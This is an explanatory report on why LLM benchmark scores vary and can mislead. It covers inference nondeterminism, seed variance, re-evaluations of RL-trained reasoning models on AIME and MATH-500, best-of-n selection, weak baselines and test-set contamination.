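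Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

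The twelve set-ups can't settle the disagreement because Yuan and colleagues compared different set-ups, not repeated runs on the same one. Changing the GPU type, GPU count or batch size can alter the order of addition even without any randomness. The measurements are valid whichever explanation is correct.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Detent*. They kept the machine fixed and ran the 1,319 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding at three loads: 8 questions at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. They used SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models. With its standard settings, changing the load changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's text on 790 questions and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the text on 484 questions and the answer on 16. In SGLang's deterministic mode, which fixes the choice of kernels, the text never changed.

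Xin and colleagues also ran 26 short tests, most of which changed the other requests in the batch or the request's position in it. With standard settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's token probabilities stayed identical to the last bit in 21 of them. Exact matches would be rare if random thread timing were disturbing every calculation, so the evidence favours the Thinking Machines account.

The changed answers hardly affected the score. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0% at the three loads, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

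Besides varying the batch size, server software may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both with Llama-3.1-8B on vLLM, the open-source program that Yuan and colleagues used. With standard settings, the model's raw token scores matched exactly in only 49 of 90 comparisons when the prompt was split differently, and in 3 of 14 when the software reused stored calculations.

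### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. Ordinary kernels are not, because they are designed to keep every GPU core busy. With hundreds of requests, the kernel can give each core a whole sum to compute. With only a few, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results, which adds the same numbers in a different order.

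A batch-invariant kernel always divides a given sum the same way, even if that leaves some cores idle. This is harder for attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, because the sum grows with the text. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, and use a different number of pieces when the GPU is busier. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the kernel always splits those 1,000 tokens into three full pieces and one of 232.

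Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with Qwen3-8B. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. Xin and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on two bigger models in 2026. Depending on the load, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. On a shared server, one request that requires determinism can also slow the others. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

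Several research systems avoid most of this slowdown. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects the choice among them. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so that the fast kernels always divide the work the same way. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape and reports a slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9%, in tests where vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time.

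### What evaluators can switch on in 2026

vLLM and SGLang both have a deterministic mode that is off by default. In vLLM, the user turns it on by setting the variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as beta and lists the models the developers have tested it on. In SGLang, the user starts the server with the flag --enable-deterministic-inference, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*.

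vLLM's batch-invariant mode doesn't work equally well for every model. Qin and colleagues compared raw token scores while varying the batch, how the prompt was split, the reuse of stored calculations, and whether the model read a text or generated it. With the mode on, Llama-3.1-8B's scores matched in all 784 comparisons. Gemma3-4B had mismatches in every category, and when only the batch changed, its scores matched in 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons, depending on the attention software. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. An evaluator who relies on this mode should check the list, then run some questions at two batch sizes to see whether the output texts match.

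Even when it works, a batch-invariant mode gives repeatable results only on the same hardware and software. FP32 gives nearly repeatable results across different machines but, according to Yuan and colleagues, takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got the same AIME score on all six A100 set-ups.

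FP32 makes flipped ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them. On the hardest coding problems in Yuan and colleagues' tests, 24% of the same model's answers still differed between at least two of the twelve set-ups, although its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

The remaining remedy is to sample several answers and average the scores, which also works for hosted models whose number format and kernels the evaluator can't choose. Yuan and colleagues recommend this whenever there is enough compute, and recommend FP32 for a single greedy run. Across the six A100 set-ups, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's greedy AIME score had a standard deviation of 5.4 points in BF16. When 64 sampled runs were averaged, the standard deviation was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so the number format no longer made a visible difference.

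Averaging several runs is often also a better use of compute. If a deterministic run takes twice as long as an ordinary one, the evaluator could do two ordinary sampled runs in the same time and begin to see how much the score varies.

### A repeatable score is still one draw

A deterministic mode resolves every near-tie the same way each time, but that doesn't make the result typical. With greedy decoding in FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems (43.3%) on every set-up, while its average over 64 sampled runs in FP32 was about 54%. Some of that gap comes from greedy decoding itself, which makes reasoning models prone to loops. In BF16, tiny changes in rounding moved the same model's score between 11 and 16 problems, which shows how much luck can add.

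Two deterministic systems can also give different scores. At the higher loads in Xin and colleagues' GSM8K test, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.63% in SGLang's deterministic mode and 94.16% with Detent. With the settings Detent had chosen for the lowest load, it scored 93.48%. Each system is designed to repeat its score exactly, but the highest and lowest scores are nine questions apart. The differences are well within chance, but someone who saw only one score couldn't know that an equally valid set-up gives a different one.

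Some papers, such as *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), report the mean of three seeds at temperature 0. That paper gives means and standard deviations for twelve models on puzzles that require tracking a changing state. Its appendix explains that the seed has no effect at temperature 0 and only labels the runs. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 16.8%, 18.6% and 19.8% on its three runs. The paper attributes such differences to batching and other effects of the hardware and software.

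These differences are too large to come from independent changes on single puzzles. With 3,500 puzzles at this accuracy, independent answers could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 1.5. Guo and colleagues conclude that something affected many answers in a run together. The scores also rose from the first run to the third for all four models whose separate runs the paper lists. If the order were random, all four would agree with a probability of 1 in 216, so the conditions probably changed between runs.

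The standard deviation in such a table therefore measures variation from the serving system during those runs. If deterministic mode worked, the standard deviation would be zero, even for a model that solves many puzzles only some of the time when its answers are sampled. Measuring how much a model's answers vary requires a temperature above 0, where a new seed produces a new draw.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against deterministic inference as a general goal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a single fixed output doesn't show how often the model would fail. The paper instead favors "distributional reproducibility", in which the frequencies of different answers stay stable across seeds, hardware and batches, even if individual answers differ. Evaluators need this stability to estimate pass@1.

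Their objection applies more to relying on one greedy answer than to deterministic software, because both vLLM and SGLang can sample with fixed seeds in their deterministic modes. An evaluator can use many seeds to measure the variation and still let others reproduce every answer. For example, in Yuan and colleagues' FP32 results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 11.25% on AIME over 64 sampled runs on each of the six A100 set-ups.

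## AIME 2024: small reasoning models re-run with ten seeds

DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, released in January 2025, is small enough for other groups to train further at low cost. Several groups trained it with reinforcement learning and published higher scores on AIME 2024, whose 30 problems come from a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad and are worth 3.3 percentage points each. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran these models ten times each with the same software, most of the published gains shrank or disappeared.

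### How developers tested their models

The table shows some of the published settings that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected for 21 open models.

| Model | Trained from | Harness | Temperature | Token limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | not stated | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| Open-RS1, RS2 and RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | lighteval | 0.6 | 32,768 | 32 |
| DeepScaleR, FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | verl | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
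| II-Thought | R1-Distill-1.5B | evalscope | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | own code | 0.6 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | lm-evaluation-harness | 0 | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | own code | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | own code | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

A single greedy run of Oat-Zero-7B is hardly comparable with an average over 64 sampled runs of R1-Distill. But the evaluations of the seven models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B all used the same temperature, top-p and token limit, and differed in the harness and the number of runs. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, the average of STILL-3's five runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the average of II-Thought's 64 runs has a standard error of 0.6 points.

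### Twenty seeds and eleven temperatures

To measure the effect of the seed alone, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models (six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion) 20 times each at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9. They reported a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. A score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and none of the AIME standard deviations in the paper's main results exceeds 8.9. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points would typically span about 15.

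A single run of each model can hide a real difference between them. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% and R1-Distill-1.5B 28.7% in the final ten-seed comparison, but with one run each, R1-Distill would match or beat DeepScaleR about one time in five. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that averages became much steadier by ten runs, and they recommend at least ten for tests as small as AIME. They used three for MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

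They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9, and then varied top-p with the temperature fixed at 0.8. Changing the temperature moved a model's average by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without adding variation.

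Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model. Picking the highest-scoring setting can inflate a model's score by luck, but averaging over ten runs limits the effect. If all eleven temperatures were equally good and each ten-run average had a standard error of 1.5 points, the best average would be about 2.4 points too high. The paper's final scores avoid this inflation because they come from a separate set of runs on rented machines.

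### Five clusters and two harnesses

The same models' average scores also varied across five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME 2024, the gap between the best and worst cluster was up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for R1-Distill-7B, the next larger model in the series. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute these gaps to hardware and low-level software.

Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the difference between machines. A ten-run average for an Open-RS model has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so five such averages would typically span 4.4 points even on identical machines. A span of 8 points would occur by chance about one time in 40, but it is less surprising as the largest of several comparisons. The 6-point span for R1-Distill-7B is not unusual.

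When answers are sampled, rounding differences on a new machine have much the same effect as a new seed. More runs should average them out, as they did for R1-Distill-7B in Yuan and colleagues' tests. A faulty software version on a cluster could still cause a bias that more runs would not remove, and detecting it would require testing on a second cluster.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models three times in each of two harnesses, lighteval and evalchemy, with the same machine, settings and seeds. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both. s1.1-7B scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy, a difference of four correct answers out of 90. This model's scores vary enough between runs that the gap could be chance. A real difference is also plausible because the harnesses use different prompts and code for reading answers, but three runs are too few to show it.

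### Which gains survived

For the final comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model in lighteval on the same type of GPU. They used ten seeds for AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 problems), and three for MATH-500 and two other mathematics tests. The table gives the mean and the standard deviation between runs for R1-Distill-1.5B and seven models trained from it to improve its accuracy. The last column averages the six test scores.

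| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 49.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 49.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 48.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 50.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 51.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 52.9 |
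| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 53.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no gains that large in their re-runs. They also found no significant improvement for STILL-3 and only modest improvements for II-Thought and FastCuRL. They conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains.

The paper's own results support a somewhat more favorable conclusion about the trained models. Each ± is the spread of single runs, which is larger than the error of the ten-run average. For DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024, the standard error is √(6.6² + 4.8²)/√10, or 2.6 points, so a lead of 8.3 points is well beyond chance for these 30 problems. FastCuRL's lead is 7.6 points with an error of 2.0, and STILL-3's is 6.0 with an error of 2.3. The paper's opening figure makes such gains look weaker than they are because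 it compares the trained models' ten-run averages with the spread of R1-Distill's single runs.

FastCuRL and DeepScaleR have about the same average score over all six tests. The difference between two of these averages has a run-to-run error of about 0.7 points, so II-Thought's gain of 3.1 points is probably real too. STILL-3's gain of 1.9 points is less certain, and the averages don't distinguish the three Open-RS models from the model they started from.

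Even the gains that remained in the re-run were smaller than the published ones. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, lists published AIME 2024 scores of 28.9% for R1-Distill-1.5B and 43.1% for DeepScaleR, a gain of 14.2 points. The re-run found almost the same score for R1-Distill-1.5B but a lower one for DeepScaleR, which reduced the gain to 8.3 points. For Light-R1-7B, trained from R1-Distill-7B, the gain was 0.7 points instead of the published 3.6.

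Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran some of the same comparisons in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. STILL-3 scored 7.87 points below its published 39.33%, and Polaris-7B scored 6.14 points below its published result. Tu and colleagues warn that some developers had used a different metric or different settings, so these gaps show how sensitive the scores are and don't prove that a model is worse than its developers believed.

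On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led R1-Distill by 9.0 points when each model had one attempt per problem. The lead fell to 0.6 points when a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, and to 0.2 points with ten attempts. So training had mainly made DeepScaleR more consistent on problems that R1-Distill could already solve sometimes. s1.1-7B, which learned from worked solutions, led its starting model by 5.7 points with one attempt and by 13.5 with ten.

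Reinforcement learning did more for base models. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the method, but Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the general Qwen2.5-7B, was an exception, beating Qwen's instruction-trained version on five of the six tests, including AIME 2024, where it scored 19.7% against 12.3%.

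Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, gives larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, up from 12.3% for the model it started from. But the comparison is uneven, because OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and R1-Distill had already received that kind of training before anyone applied reinforcement learning to it. Its baseline therefore already included the easiest gains.

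*JustRL* (2025) describes a simpler form of reinforcement learning that brought the same small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, to an average of 54.87% on nine mathematics tests. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage method that used twice the compute, reached 53.08%. With 32 runs per test, the seed used for testing should matter little, but the seed used for training may still matter. Jiang and colleagues' trained copies of this model differed by up to 1.7 points, so a lead of 1.8 points between one model from each method doesn't establish which method is better.

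### Overfitting or a harder exam

All the models trained from R1-Distill scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such drops as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits, improving results on a familiar test without improving the underlying skill. But the R1-Distill models also scored lower on AIME 2025 before any reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-1.5B dropped from 28.7% to 22.3%, and R1-Distill-7B dropped from 52.3% to 39.0%.

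A harder exam would produce the same pattern. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both exams for twelve models, including OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Microsoft's own models. Eleven scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and one scored the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, which had only supervised fine-tuning, fell the most, by 17.8 points. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which also had only supervised fine-tuning, fell by 11.5 points, but the version with added reinforcement learning fell by only 3.3. If reinforcement learning were the main cause, the version trained with it should have fallen more than the other two models.

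Abdin and colleagues also tested models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. Most did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 problems than on those from other years. The 1994 problems had been public for three decades, so the low scores on them are unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity.

Comparing each model's gain on the two exams is a better test of overfitting, because a harder exam also lowers the starting model's score. The table compares these gains using Hochlehnert and colleagues' averages.

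| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 |
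| OpenThinker2 (supervised) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.7 | 33.7 |

The difference between the two gains has an error of roughly 2 to 4 points, so the evidence of overfitting is weak for the models trained from R1-Distill. FastCuRL and STILL-3 gained less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but the difference was little more than one standard error. DeepScaleR gained about the same on both, although its AIME 2025 gain is only 4.4 points in another table in the paper.

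LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B, by contrast, gained well beyond chance on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025. Overfitting is one explanation. Another is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorised some of the 2024 problems before this training, which would fit its own drop from 20.7% on the 2024 exam to 8.7% on the 2025 exam. A third is that the newer exam contained few problems that a model this weak could solve. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since Open-Reasoner-Zero kept nearly all its gain. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a smaller drop, from 22.3% to 18.1%, for an RL-trained model that DeepSeek built from the older Qwen2-Math-7B.

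### The best of ten runs

A developer can also raise a published score without any training by running a model several times and reporting the best run. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that ten runs all stay below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%, so the best of ten is above it half the time. On average, the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

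For R1-Distill-1.5B, that gives 28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8, or about 36%:

| Runs tried | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 28.7% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 32.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 34.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 36.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 37.7% |

The best of ten runs of the original model would look as good as FastCuRL's average, and the best of 20 would look better than DeepScaleR's.

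Picking a lucky checkpoint could explain part of the gap between these two models' published scores and the lower scores in the re-run. A lucky run can't explain it, because the developers published averages over 16 runs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and developers usually test many before choosing one to release. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest-scoring one would come out 1.8 points too high with 16 runs each and 3.3 points too high with five. Abdin and colleagues state that they chose the final version of their reinforcement-learning model by its AIME 2024 score, so its AIME 2025 score is safer to quote.

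In April 2025, this kind of selection led to a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and that developers could keep the scores of unreleased variants secret. One Meta model then entered the public table in second place, according to the abstract of the paper's conference version. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants added about 50 points. Arena, as the operators now call themselves, replied that the two copies' error ranges overlapped, and that choosing among 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes and less as new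 votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note on an earlier version of the simulation, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences in quality, and that finding the better variant is part of what a benchmark is for. That is a fair objection to the 50 points, but luck alone can still matter early on. The two copies had error ranges of about 20 points either way, and the best of 27 identical copies with errors that large would start out roughly 20 points too high. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, allows every developer to test several variants and marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes.

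### Larger models and other tasks

Larger models vary between runs too. Abdin and colleagues ran several models 50 times each on AIME 2025 and report that accuracy ranged from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B and from 70% to 100% for o3-mini. These ranges come from smoothed curves, which extend beyond the actual scores. They give a standard deviation of 5.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, and with that deviation 50 runs would normally span about 26 points rather than the reported 40.

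With such a spread, single runs reliably rank two models only when the gap between them is large. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the version trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 78.0% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B averaged 51.5%, and a single run of each would almost never rank them in the wrong order. o3-mini averaged 82.5%, only 4.5 points above Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and a single run of each would reverse that order about one time in four.

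Averaging five runs of each model would make a comparison more reliable, but not conclusive. Abdin and colleagues warn that two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME. Given the standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, two such averages would differ by at least 5 points about one time in six, and by at least 10 points less than one time in 100.

The problem extends beyond mathematics. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran every test 30 times on six tasks, including coding, science questions and writing sonnets. They compared twelve models, and ten strategies for using a single model, such as having it search through several lines of reasoning. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the top strategy beat the second-best in 77% of paired runs, and the top model beat the second-best in 88%. If scores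 are roughly normally distributed, averaging ten runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 99% on the same questions.

In Potatmitis and colleagues' tests, the spread between runs was similar at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and sometimes wider at 0. They used commercial services, where batching can change the output, and some of the strategies also involve random choices.

Clearer prompts and better code for reading answers raised the average score of every strategy but left the spread between runs almost unchanged.

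### Baselines that were too low

If a poor prompt or poor answer-reading code lowers the starting model's score, further training looks more effective than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below what Qwen or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In several cases, even the trained model's reported score was below those other measurements of the starting model.

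One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when training rewarded correct answers, 21.4 when it gave rewards at random and 16.4 when it rewarded only the format. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With a baseline 15 points higher, those gains would fall to about 14, 6 and 1 points.

This subtraction assumes that better testing would not have raised the trained models' scores as well. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't run the trained models themselves. Some of Qwen's official scores also came from prompts that included solved examples, while some of the trained models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues reply that solved examples take no effort to add, so a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat them. That is a reasonable standard for whether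 the training was worthwhile, but measuring how much the model learned requires testing it the same way before and after training.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) made such a comparison for released models. Lyu had starting models and their trained versions answer the same questions, then scored the stored answers twice, once with code from public repositories and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in a typeset box or in the text. Most of the public code looks for an answer in the box first.

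In one example, the starting model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but code that checks only the box marked only the trained model's answer correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, scoring with that code showed a gain of 30.6 points from training. Scoring the same answers with the more flexible program showed a gain of 9.8 points.

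The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Lyu attributes 82% of the original gain to answer format, counting only comparisons with a clear gain. The share is 75% when every comparison with a non-zero gain is included. It was 77% when other language models read a sample of the answers in place of Lyu's program, so the result doesn't depend on that program.

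Answer format doesn't explain every low baseline. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the starting and the trained models put nearly all their readable answers in a box, and the gain from format was close to zero when scored with code that reads the box. A low MATH-500 baseline in a similar set-up would more likely come from the prompt, the sampling settings or the token limit. Format also explained almost none of the gain for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models from another developer, where the starting model already used the box when asked.

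## MATH-500: Qwen2.5 against Llama 3.1

In mid-2025, several papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, scored much higher on MATH-500 after training with little or no useful feedback, in one case even with random rewards. The same training did little for Llama 3.1. Researchers disagree about whether Qwen had better reasoning habits or had already been trained on the test problems.

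The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each training problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct reward with worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

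| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a typeset box | 13.8 |

Except for the gain from random rewards, these figures differ by up to 2.6 points from the ones Chandak and colleagues quoted.

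Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%. Training with correct rewards raised its score by about 7 points, while training with random rewards lowered it by 6.4. OLMo2-7B, whose training data is public, gained substantially only from correct rewards.

### A chat template that costs 20 points

The starting score of 49.4% is low partly because Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default chat prompt on a base model, which has not been trained on chats. To measure the effect of the prompt, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran each model on MATH-500 with and without its official chat template. They tested both setups with greedy decoding, then averaged 16 sampled runs at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8.

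| Model | Template, greedy | Template, avg@16 | No template, greedy | No template, avg@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6 | 48.8 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 38.2 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8 | 38.2 | 43.6 | 39.6 |

The template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 20 points with either decoding method. Switching between greedy decoding and sampling changed the score by less than 4 points. The instruction-trained models did about as well or slightly better without the template, although Hochlehnert and colleagues had found that such models consistently lose accuracy without one.

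Shao and colleagues' model scored 70.8% after training with random rewards. The untrained model scores 72.2% with greedy decoding and no template, so most of the apparent gain may come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. Training with correct rewards brought the model to 78.5%, 6.3 points above the untrained model's best score, though the trained models might also have scored higher without the template.

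Shao and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried five prompts on the untrained model. Its score ranged from 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt to 68.8% with a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler text. This 19.4-point gain was almost as large as the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards. The share of answers that the scoring software could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so more readable answers explain only a small part of the gain. The paper also reports that not every irrelevant prompt helps.

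The prompt also changes the gap between the two families. In Wu and colleagues' sampled results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 10.6 points when both use their templates and by 28.9 points when neither does.

### Completing a problem from its first 60%

A better prompt explains why the starting score was too low, but not why an untrained 7-billion-parameter model could reach 72%. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. MATH-500 comes from a collection published in 2021, and copies with worked solutions are easy to find online.

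One test for leaked questions was to give a model only the first part of a problem and let it continue the text with greedy decoding and no template. In one example, the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original problem word for word, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different problem, about divisors.

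Each cell in the table gives the percentages of problems that the model completed exactly when given 80%, 60% and 40% of the problem.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2 | 40.2 / 21.2 / 8.2 | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4 / 42.2 / 36.1 | 49.4 / 33.7 / 28.9 | 4.8 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 30.0 / 13.3 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 0 / 0 |
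| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 |

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text exactly for 273 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 19. None of the models tested could complete any problems from LiveMathBench, which is newer than all of them.

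The results for 80% show why the test needs a control. Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems, and all three models completed 4% or 5% of LiveMathBench problems that they could not have seen. The last fifth of a problem is sometimes easy to guess, for example when it is a stock phrase like "Express your answer in simplest radical form." Without a control, an evaluator might count all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 65.8% as memorised. Llama may be an imperfect control, since it completed more of MATH-500 than of LiveMathBench, perhaps because the older problems have more predictable endings or because it had seen some of them too.

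Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 2.4%. The Llama base model is a poor control because it got only 1.6% right with the complete problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better control. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with the complete problems to 15.0% with the first 60%, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

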